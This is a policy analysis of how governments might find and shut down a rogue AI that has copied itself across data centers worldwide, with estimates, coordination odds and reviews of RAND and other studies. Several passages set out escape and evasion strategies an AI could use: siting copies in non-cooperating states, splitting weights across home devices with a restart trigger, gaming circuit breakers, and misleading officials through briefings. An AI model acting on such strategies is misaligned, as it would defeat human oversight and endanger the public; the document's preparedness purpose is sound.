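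AI models are unusually easy to replicate because their weights normally stay the same while they run, so copies stay identical without exchanging any data. A bank, by contrast, has to keep every copy of its accounts in agreement, which is difficult over long distances. An AI agent's notes on unfinished work do change, however, and an agent that lost them would have to start that work again.

AWS already spreads requests for some AI models around the world. Its *Global cross-Region inference* describes a service that can process a customer's request in any supported commercial region and costs about 10% less than one that keeps the request within one part of the world. The customer's logs stay in the region where the request began, so they may be in a different country from the chips that processed it.

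AWS also has a European version of this routing. According to a 2025 AWS listing, it could send requests for one Claude model from Zurich to regions in Sweden, France, Italy, Spain, Ireland and Germany. If Germany closed the Frankfurt region, the other five could take over its share of the requests. The European list of regions is fixed, while the global list grows as AWS opens new ones.

Failover needs spare capacity, which ran short when one of Google's London zones failed. A rogue AI posing as a small customer would need far fewer chips than a popular AI service, so such a shortage might hardly affect it.

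### Who still controls the copies?

If the developer cooperates and knows where every copy is, the location of the machines hardly matters. The developer can send a stop command to all of them, and its home state can order it to do so, as the United States did with Anthropic's Fable 5. But the developer needs a complete list of copies, including test copies and researchers' experiments. It also has to turn off failover, or the software may treat the shutdown as a fault and start replacement copies.

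The problem is harder if the developer has lost control of the AI, perhaps because it has copied itself to rented servers, but every operator is willing to help. Each operator then has to search its own sites. It can look for new accounts that rent many chips, ask those customers to prove who they are, and compare stored files with the AI's weights, unless the AI has encrypted its copy. The US government could still do a lot alone, because American companies own most of the world's AI chips and could search their foreign sites too. Chinese operators and most smaller foreign ones would have to act voluntarily or under orders from their own governments.

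Operators could search even if the links between regions were down. AWS designed its regional control planes to work for at least 24 hours without the global one, so local staff could still use them to stop a tenant.

The hardest case is when copies run on machines without their operators' knowledge. The AI might have hijacked a university's cluster, or rented chips from a small company under a false name. No government can send an order to an operator it has not identified, so each host state would have to find the copies on its own territory. Copies abroad could break back into machines the police had cleaned, much as the Emotet botnet returned after its takedown.

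An AI could go from the easiest case to the hardest within minutes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a brief period in which a capable AI has escaped but still depends on machines that authorities can identify. The state that hosts those machines might then be able to stop the AI without other governments' help.

### How many copies could one campus run?

Developers keep the size of their best models secret, so any estimate of the hardware they need depends on assumptions. If a frontier model's weights consist of 2 trillion numbers, called parameters, and each is stored in a single byte, the weights fill 2 terabytes of memory. If the model needs another 2 terabytes for the tasks it is working on, one copy takes up 4 terabytes. A server with eight recent Nvidia chips has about 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, so one copy needs three servers, or 24 chips.

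At Abilene's rate of about 2 kilowatts per chip, a copy uses 48 kilowatts. A campus with 1 gigawatt for its computing equipment could therefore run

1,000,000 / 48 ≈ 21,000 copies.

If each copy can work on 100 tasks at once, the campus can handle about 2 million tasks at a time. A model five times as large would need 14 servers per copy, so the campus could run only about 4,500 copies. A model a quarter of the original size would fit on one server, and the campus could run about 62,000 copies.

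Shutting down a data center campus would stop all the copies of an AI running there, but an escaped AI needs only three servers elsewhere to keep running, and it could send them its weights within minutes.

### What is left when most states act?

The world's AI chips have the computing power of about 44 million H100s. A recent chip is worth roughly two and a half H100s, so a copy that needs 24 of them takes up about 60 H100-equivalents. All the AI chips in the world could then run about 730,000 copies. Suppose a rogue AI has secretly obtained 1% of the chips in every country, enough for 7,300 copies, and that some states then switch off every AI chip on their territory:

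| Share of world capacity switched off | Copies the remaining chips could run | Copies of the rogue AI left | Time for a project that all 7,300 copies could finish in 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 730,000 | 7,300 | 10 days |
| 50% | 365,000 | 3,650 | 20 days |
| 90% | 73,000 | 730 | 100 days |
| 99% | 7,300 | 73 | 1,000 days |

The United States has about 72% of the capacity, so it could pass 50% alone. Adding China would bring the total to about 82%, so reaching 90% would take other countries too. Reaching 99% would take many more governments, including some that host only a few clusters.

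Switching off 99% of the AI's capacity would stretch a ten-day research project to almost three years, assuming the copies could divide the work perfectly. But each remaining copy would run as fast as before, so one that could find a software flaw in an hour could still do so, and 73 copies working on 100 tasks each could attack thousands of targets at once. A shutdown would therefore hinder plans that need a great deal of computing, such as training a better model, more than it would hinder fraud or hacking.

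The survivors might also multiply by stealing or renting more chips. If a fraction *r* of the copies survives and their number doubles every *T* months, they need

*t* = *T* log₂(1/*r*)

months to recover. With one doubling a month, an AI would recover from a 50% loss in one month, from a 90% loss in a little over three, and from a 99% loss in between six and seven. After a 99% shutdown, however, it would need every AI chip still running in the world to get back to 7,300 copies. It would be unlikely to recover fully unless governments turned their data centers back on.

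The table optimistically assumes that the AI is spread evenly over the world. An AI that expected a shutdown would put its copies in the countries least likely to join the shutdown. If those countries held 10% of the world's AI chips and all 7,300 copies, the other countries could switch off the remaining 90% of the chips without stopping a single copy.

Destroying the AI is harder still, because its weights remain in storage after the power goes off. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from threat neutralization, which ensures it cannot return. He describes an AI that splits its weights among many people's devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when it detects that governments are lifting their restrictions.

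Such an AI would run slowly on home devices, but it could copy itself to a data center as soon as one reopened. Gruetzemacher therefore suggests restarting data centers in a "safe mode" for checks before they return to normal work. Every state would have to do this, because any state that reopened its data centers carelessly could let the AI back in. He thinks the only sure method is to keep some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely, and that governments are unlikely to choose this.

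### Getting ten states to act

Suppose ten states host copies of the AI, all ten must act to stop it, and each has a 90% chance of acting. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten act is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For that chance to reach 90%, each state would need about a 99% chance of acting.

A coalition is much more likely to succeed if it doesn't need every state to act. The chance that at least nine of the ten act is 74%, and the chance that at least eight act is 93%. So a coalition could quite reliably reduce the number of copies, though it would usually fail to stop them all.

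Real governments do not decide independently. They see much of the same evidence and watch what their allies do. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance of a complete shutdown would be 90%. Governments can also improve the odds by preparing together. Apart from the first row, the probabilities below are only illustrations:

| Arrangement | Assumption | Chance of stopping the AI in all ten states |
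|---|---|---|
| None | Each state acts independently with probability 0.9 | 35% |
| Common operator | One company runs the machines in six of the states and stops them all with probability 0.9 | 59% |
| Treaty with drills | Each state's probability rises to 0.97 | 74% |
| Shared alarm | The alarm works with probability 0.95, and each state then acts with probability 0.99 | 86% |
| Home state as backup | If any host state fails, one home state can stop the machines in all ten with probability 0.9 | 93% |

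A common operator helps because one shutdown decision replaces six, but if the AI has tampered with that company's software, the shutdown could fail in all six states at once. The backup arrangement gives the best result, but it covers only machines that the home state's companies control, not hijacked computers.

A treaty could settle in advance who gives the order and what evidence is enough. Mengesha, of the University of Amsterdam, argues that AI safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect preparing to coordinate afterwards. The few institutions that pay for this preparation do too little of it because everyone shares the benefits. Mengesha proposes that institutions exchange notes on what they would do in particular situations and how they would decide. A government that knew its neighbour's plan would have less reason to wait before acting.

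States could adapt the warning levels in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* as a shared alarm. The levels run from 0, for normal operation, to 5, when human control has fundamentally failed and little can be done to contain the harm. At level 4, incidents are widespread and cause measurable harm, and there is evidence that AI systems are hiding what they do. States that waited for level 5 to act would probably be too late. Because the levels describe AI risk in general, governments would still need a rule for deciding when a particular system had become an emergency.

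*When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a post on LessWrong, offers one such rule, a sequence of eight criteria. It tests them against real incidents and stresses that the alarm must come early enough for coordination to be useful. But an early alarm will be wrong more often, and a false alarm shared by ten states could close data centers in all of them.

These calculations leave out timing. If one state acted an hour after the rest, a single 100-gigabit connection could carry 22 copies of the weights out of its territory during that hour. States would therefore do better to agree to shut down at the same minute.

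### Could the United States act on the whole world?

In a study for RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States could conceivably take at short notice, with worldwide effect and without other states' cooperation. He assumed an extreme emergency in which an AI has spread or will probably spread around the world, threatens humanity and the US government, and can keep going without people to maintain it. He found serious problems with all three measures.

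The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires on the ground. At its peak of 50,000 volts per meter, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna, possibly enough to destroy small components connected to it. But a metal-clad building without windows weakens the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Each explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

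Nobody can know how well the pulse would work without trying it. It could wreck the electricity grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake it for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer writes that if the authorities knew which data centers mattered, they might prefer to cut the power to the cluster or region containing them.

Shutting down the global Internet would do less physical damage but might be impossible. The government could try to make the largest network companies stop directing traffic, but many of them are outside the United States. It might be easier to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run these servers are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, many computers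 keep local copies of the records, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

Disconnecting the cables would be more thorough, but there are more than 1,500 Internet exchange points by one count, and over 600 active or planned submarine cables. Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect everything in any useful time. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate the search for the remaining copies without the Internet.

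The last option is to use other AI systems against the rogue one. Programs that Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find and delete its copies. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are highly speculative. A hunter with enough freedom to defeat a rogue AI might also escape human control. The hunter's main advantage would be open access to whole data centers, while the rogue AI had to scavenge for chips. Governments would lose that advantage if they had already switched off their data centers.

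Vermeer was looking for options with global reach, so he left out more local measures, including cutting power to data centers and dividing up networks. He also left out attempts to deter or persuade the AI. He calls these approaches likely critical parts of an overall strategy, so his study is not evidence that host-state shutdowns would fail. It gives some support to preparing them, since he concludes that quick local, regional and national responses, coordinated in advance, could replace unilateral global action that would probably fail.

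### Plans for responding

In a broader RAND report published four months earlier, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on which warning signs matter and no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A probability of 0.9 per state therefore looks generous, because ten governments that disagree about what counts as an emergency are unlikely to act together. Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition, regular exercises and better tracking of computing resources. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

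Gruetzemacher describes three classes of government response. Class 0 covers measures up to closing a single data center. Class 1 includes shutting down computing clusters or whole cloud regions and cutting network links. Class 2 means emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure such as power, which could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. A government should move to a higher class only when the AI threatens about as much damage as the response would cause.

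Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to call for closing just two or three data centers. He reasons that if closing one is not enough, the AI has probably spread widely, and the response will have to be much larger. This seems right for an AI that has been copying itself in secret, but less convincing for one in a known cloud account, where ordinary failover might have moved it to one other zone.

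He also distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance by an AI. For accidents, such as trading programs that drive each other out of control, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like the ones that halt stock markets. Against an AI that is resisting, he recommends that officials take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Automatic breakers would suit a group of states because governments wouldn't have to contact each other before the breakers acted. But a hostile AI that learned what triggers the breakers could avoid triggering them, or could trip them on purpose to cause damage.

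Gruetzemacher acknowledges that international coordination is the largest gap in the framework. He writes that no nation could manage a major distributed incident without either getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. Vermeer agrees, but their views are not entirely independent, since Gruetzemacher was one of the two peer reviewers of Vermeer's study.

### Calling another government

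Governments already have several ways to contact each other in an emergency, but these were set up for dangers other than AI. Washington and Moscow have had a direct line since 1963, and in 2013 they agreed on a similar one for cyber incidents. Each member of the main cybercrime convention must keep a contact point open 24 hours a day, but China and Russia have not joined. National cybersecurity teams exchange technical warnings through their own network, and since 2024 the United Nations has kept a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for cyber incidents.

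These channels can carry a warning, but the person who receives it may have no authority to close a data center. The cybercrime contacts, for example, mainly help foreign police preserve data and collect evidence. *AI security policy*, from the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, points out that California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, but that reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it. The nonprofit says the United States has no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

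According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Chinese authorities classify AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025. Separate national plans could still conflict. If one government's plan was to cut its international links immediately, it might lose contact with the others while they were trying to agree on a time for the shutdown.

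A government may also ignore the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined to speak to the US defense secretary. In an AI emergency, officials would need to verify that a call was genuine, perhaps with codes exchanged in person and a line that did not use the public Internet.

*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone with five years' experience in humanitarian emergencies, asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency. International organisations could do part of this work. Chatham House, a London policy institute, suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. It also suggests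 that the UN's technology office could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. Both bodies could start without a new treaty, but they could not order a country to switch off a data center.

The closest model for a duty to warn comes from nuclear safety. Swedish power station workers detected the fallout from Chernobyl two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had announced it. Later that year, governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify other countries that a nuclear accident could affect. An AI version could require a state to report an escaped system within an hour and share the information others would need to recognise its weights and accounts. States might hesitate to admit that they had lost control of a valuable model, or to share details that could help a rival copy it.

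Chatham House (2026) notes that lasting international regimes more often follow disasters than foresight, and thinks an AI crisis could briefly make cooperation possible. A treaty signed after a crisis would help only with the next one, but governments can rehearse a joint shutdown without a treaty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, which RAND has run four times, in which a simulated US National Security Council committee responds to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. If officials from several countries took part and each had to reach a real data center operator, the exercise would show how long a joint shutdown takes.

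## Would governments act against data centers their economies depend on?

A government would probably close a single data center once an AI running there had visibly hurt people. It would be much slower to close many on a warning alone, because the economic cost would be certain while the danger was still in doubt. No government has faced that choice yet. The closest evidence comes from bans on new data centers, a Dutch intervention in a chipmaker, official reactions to the AI break-ins of 2026, and a crisis exercise that RAND ran with current and former officials.

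### Weighing the costs

Let *p* be the probability that an AI causes a catastrophe if nobody stops it, *C* the cost of that catastrophe, *s* the share of the cost that a shutdown would prevent, and *K* the cost of the shutdown. Shutting down is worthwhile if

*p* × *C* × *s* > *K*.

Suppose the US government is considering closing every large AI data center in the country for ten days. Let *K* be $50 billion, about seven times the estimated cost of the Microsoft outage of November 2026, and let *C* be $10 trillion. (The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion.) If the shutdown would prevent half the damage, it is worthwhile when *p* is above 1%.

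Officials would have to work out *p* from an unreliable alarm. Suppose they had put the chance of such an emergency at 1 in 1,000, and the alarm sounds in 90% of real emergencies but also 5% of the time when there isn't one. By Bayes' rule, the probability after the alarm is

*p* = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.8%.

About 98% of alarms are therefore false, but the shutdown is still worth ordering because its expected benefit is about $88 billion. Modest changes can reverse this conclusion, as these examples show, all with *C* at $10 trillion.

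| Situation | *p* | *s* | *K* | Expected benefit | Shut down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm as described | 1.8% | 50% | $50 billion | $88 billion | Yes |
| Twice as many false alarms | 0.9% | 50% | $50 billion | $45 billion | No |
| Shutdown costs three times as much | 1.8% | 50% | $150 billion | $88 billion | No |
| Officials wait for proof while the AI spreads | 20% | 2% | $50 billion | $40 billion | No |
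| One campus closed for a day at the first alarm | 1.8% | 5% | $0.1 billion | $9 billion | Yes |

If officials wait, they get better evidence, but in that example the AI has by then copied itself so widely that closing the data centers hardly helps. Closing one campus at the first alarm would be worthwhile even if the benefit were only an eightieth of what officials estimated. Under the formula, early, narrow measures are therefore better, provided officials know which campus to close.

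Politicians have reasons to want more certainty than the formula requires. Voters would feel the effects of a shutdown within hours, but they would not see a catastrophe that was prevented. An official who followed the formula would usually close the data centers unnecessarily, and might lose the job before a shutdown proved necessary. A host state may also count only the damage to its own people. If nine-tenths of the harm would fall abroad, its *C* drops to $1 trillion and the required probability rises to 10%. But human extinction has no sensible dollar value, and a large enough figure for it would justify a shutdown after almost any alarm.

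### The economic stake in AI

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate, reported in Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Business investment rose at a 12.7% rate, and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4%. *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a report that AI could account for about a third of growth. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment contributed about 1.3 percentage points to growth, according to EconoTimes (2026).

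These estimates probably overstate what the country would lose, because American companies import much of their AI equipment and imports count against GDP. The economist Menzie Chinn calculates in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth in the third quarter as investment in computers and software added. His figures leave out the construction of data centers and power stations, which employs people in the United States.

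The growth also comes mostly from building and equipping data centers, and a ten-day closure of finished ones would not stop that work. The bigger economic danger is that investors would panic. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes the strong growth in consumer spending to stock market gains and considers the economy vulnerable to the collapse of an AI bubble. A fall of just 1% in American share prices erases more than $500 billion in market value, ten times *K* in the example. That is a loss on paper and not lost output, but a president would hear about it the same day.

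Governments would also lose some of their own tools. Jackson (2026) notes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, that governments are rapidly bringing AI into systems ranging from administration to national defense. If those systems run in the data centers that officials want to close, the shutdown could hamper the emergency response.

Rivalry with China adds to the reluctance. Jackson describes competition between countries as five races, which include developing the most advanced AI, using it in the military and adopting it across the economy. He argues that a country which handles AI accidents well could overtake one that got advanced AI first, because the final outcome depends on AI's benefits minus its damage. This is sensible advice for a decade of competition, but a president in a crisis may think more about the lead the country could lose that month.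 A ten-day pause would reduce that lead only slightly unless the race was extremely close or investors fled.

Companies' political spending seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, belongs to a network that spent millions on the 2026 midterm elections. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, concludes that the industry had little to show for such spending. But companies can influence a government in other ways, because it needs their engineers to explain what an AI is doing. Their influence can also favour a shutdown, as when a warning from Amazon's chief executive led to the June order against Anthropic.

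### Blocking a new data center and closing a working one

American politicians have become much more willing to stop data centers before anyone builds them. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to pause large new data centers. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that the state will issue no permits for up to a year while regulators write environmental and energy standards. The pause applies to projects that need more than 50 megawatts, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), and lawmakers in 14 states have introduced bills to restrict new data centers.

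On 3 November, voters decided 41 local measures on data centers. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that all but one went against the industry. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities banned data centers outright, while four more, including Sunbury, banned those that use over 25 megawatts. Sunbury's ban could endanger a $2 billion Amazon project, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit Data Center Growth* (2026).

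Opposition to data centers extends beyond these towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data center construction. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for statewide pauses, according to Ruddock. In Georgia, after two years of campaigning over electricity bills, Democrats took control of the state's utility commission for the first time since 1996. In Britain, 20 MPs signed a motion, published in August, for a national moratorium on new AI data centers (UK Parliament, 2026).

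However, these campaigns are about electricity bills, water, noise and the climate. None of the measures was a response to the danger of a rogue AI, and none is known to have closed a working data center. A working data center is probably harder to close than a planned one is to block, because it already has staff, customers and often a county that relies on its taxes.

Officials can defend a data center even before it is built. In the spring of 2026, Maine's legislature approved an 18-month pause on facilities above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in Jay, a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Hochul's decision was easier because the biggest data centers had mostly gone to other states. China's ban on cryptocurrency mining shut down working machines, but Chinese planners thought the industry contributed little to the economy.

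Public hostility to data centers could still help in an emergency, because a governor whose voters dislike them would face less political backlash for closing one. The poll that Lieu's office cited found 86% support for a shutdown capability, but that is less reassuring, because people may want the capability and still object when officials use it and a banking app stops working.

A state's ban on new data centers can also put chips beyond the reach of both state and federal police, if the company responds by building in another country.

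### The Dutch intervention in Nexperia

The Netherlands has shown that a small trading country will confront a powerful foreign owner. On 30 September 2025, its economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia supplies chips for cars and consumer electronics. According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the order allowed the minister to block or reverse company decisions while production continued.

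The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) accuses Nexperia's chief executive of improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. No minister had used the Act since 1952. China responded to the Dutch order by restricting exports from all of Nexperia's Chinese sites, which threatened supplies to European carmakers. On 19 November, after talks with the Chinese authorities, the minister, Vincent Karremans, suspended the seven-week-old order as a "constructive step".

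A separate court case has lasted much longer. Members of Nexperia's board had asked an Amsterdam court to investigate the company, and the court suspended the chief executive and placed all but one of the shares with a trustee. On 11 November 2026 it ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing the officials it had appointed. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that, according to Wingtech, most of the order's obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China.

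Nexperia has in effect split in two. According to the court-appointed officials, Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, and the rest of the company is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to make up for lost supply. In August a Chinese court froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. Wingtech has suffered too. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 fell 94% from a year earlier after Nexperia's Dutch business stopped sending silicon wafers to China, according to *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

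The case is weak evidence that a government would accept the economic damage of a shutdown, because the minister was trying to keep production in Europe. It is better evidence of how retaliation affects a government's decisions. If the Netherlands closed an American company's AI cluster against Washington's wishes, the United States could withhold chips or cloud services, and a Dutch minister might again reverse course within weeks. The court's measures were harder to negotiate away, because the government could tell China that it had no power over the judges. A shutdown law that let a court take over the order after the first few days might give a small host state similar protection.

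### What governments did after the break-ins

Several AI models entered real companies' systems during tests in 2026. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) says that OpenAI's model carried out tens of thousands of actions in the Hugging Face break-in, and that several AI agents had exchanged messages about vulnerabilities and strategies. Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases of their own. No government is known to have responded by closing a data center.

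The White House relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. On 3 December the White House said that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

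Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 that would cover human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. The European Commission has stronger legal powers and plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters. Some lawyers argue that the EU's exemption for research covers the tests in which the models got out.

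The American commitments will take effect soonest, but a company can abandon them. The Commission can impose fines, though an investigation may take months. Burnham's compact is still a proposal. None of the three gives officials a faster way to stop a running model. The White House standards could help indirectly if they require auditors to check that each company can shut down its own models.

This mild response does not prove that governments would hesitate in a worse case. By the time officials learned of the break-ins, the tests had generally ended, so closing a data center would have prevented almost nothing (in the formula, *s* was close to zero). The US government acted far more forcefully in June, when it took Anthropic's models offline within hours over a threat that had not yet materialised. That order also did little harm to anyone except Anthropic and its customers. Lieu objects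 that officials had no milder option, writing that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure."

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has tested how American officials might behave in a much worse case. Over two months beginning in spring 2025, Smith and colleagues ran a two-hour simulated National Security Council meeting with four groups, none of which had to prepare. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of officials.

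Participants first heard that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The exercise then moved forward a week, and participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, for no known reason.

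Participants were slow to agree on a response in the first round because they didn't know who was responsible. If China had attacked, they thought the United States should treat it as an act of war and prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, the United States would need China's help to lock down networks. It could hardly do both, so participants looked for measures that made sense in either case. They settled on strengthening cyber defenses, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

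In the second round, all four groups wanted to attack the AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer, a co-author of the exercise, examined separately. They also wanted to work with other countries, including China, but had no channel prepared for doing so.

Participants faced severe practical obstacles. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could shut them down in a coordinated way. They had no list of what to unplug, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They could not estimate the economic effects of the measures they wanted. Much of the expertise they needed was in private AI companies, and one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephones and networks they would use to call for help.

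Fear of further attacks made participants favour more aggressive measures despite the disruption, so unwillingness to act was not the main problem. Officials who are unsure what an AI will do next may therefore be more inclined to order a shutdown, but doubt about whether there is an AI at all holds them back.

Officials would probably be less bold than the exercise suggests. In the scenario, people had already died before the first discussion began, so it did not test whether anyone would act on a warning. Participants did not face a falling stock market, an election or pressure from companies, and two-thirds of them had analysts' jobs. Smith and colleagues also report themes from the discussions without counting how many people supported each measure. Still, participants considered some measures safe before they knew who the attacker was, including isolating suspect data centers. A government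 could prepare to do that without first settling whether rogue AI is likely.

### Does dependence weaken the will to act?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, raises the possibility that governments will stop wanting to weigh the cost of a shutdown on their citizens' behalf. States serve their people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI comes to do most of the work, states will depend on it for their income and for much of their administration. People could then gradually lose their influence over the state without any AI seizing power.

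Both kinds of dependence would affect a government's decision to shut down data centers. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies would lose revenue by closing their data centers. Officials who use AI to assess threats would be relying on one AI system to judge how dangerous another is. If that assessment were falsely reassuring, they would underestimate *p* while *K* was rising.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future with rentier states, which earn most of their income from natural resources such as oil and so need their people's labour less. The paper names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries that spend heavily on their citizens. Norway has also earned huge sums from oil but remained a democracy,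 probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. The comparison therefore supports the narrower conclusion that timing matters. The paper recommends that governments introduce a tax on AI use before they lose the incentive to do so.

Dependence on AI for revenue is still limited. Many American states give up revenue to attract data centers. Ruddock cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for them will cost the state about $3.3 billion. But some local governments already depend on data centers. In Loudoun County, Virginia, they provide almost a third of local revenue, according to a 2024 study for the state legislature. A county would not decide on an emergency shutdown, but whoever did would certainly hear from its representatives.

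One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that modern states have long depended on banks and power companies without losing authority over them. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States for about a week. In September 2008 regulators seized Washington Mutual, which had $307 billion in assets, and sold it to JPMorgan Chase the same evening. Its branches opened the next morning. Within days of the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the German government ordered seven of the country's 17 reactors to shut down. Courts later ruled that the order for one plant, Biblis, had been unlawful, but the reactors never restarted.

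These cases show that a state can close something its economy needs. But each government acted after a visible disaster or during a panic, and customers mostly had an alternative. Germany had other power plants, and Washington Mutual's depositors had JPMorgan. Two months after closing Washington Mutual, the US government rescued Citigroup, a bank several times larger, when it came close to failing. The government still had legal authority over the largest banks, but the economy's dependence on them had made closing one almost unthinkable.

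The Groningen gas field in the Netherlands, which had earned the Dutch state hundreds of billions of euros, is a closer test of the argument about revenue. Gas extraction caused earthquakes, and the strongest, in 2012, damaged many homes. Production rose the following year. The government ended regular production only in October 2023, months after a parliamentary inquiry found that it had long put gas income ahead of residents' safety. The state eventually closed a profitable industry to protect its people, but this took 11 years from the 2012 earthquake, and an AI emergency might allow only hours.

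Unlike banks, AI systems can also write their regulators' briefings. A government could reduce that risk by having people assess the danger from an AI system, using tools that don't run on the developer's models or in its data centers. It could also copy the preparations that made Washington Mutual easy to close. Bank regulators had the legal power to take over a failing bank, staff who knew its books, and a buyer ready to take its customers. For a large AI company, the equivalent of that buyer would be a tested replacement for its model.
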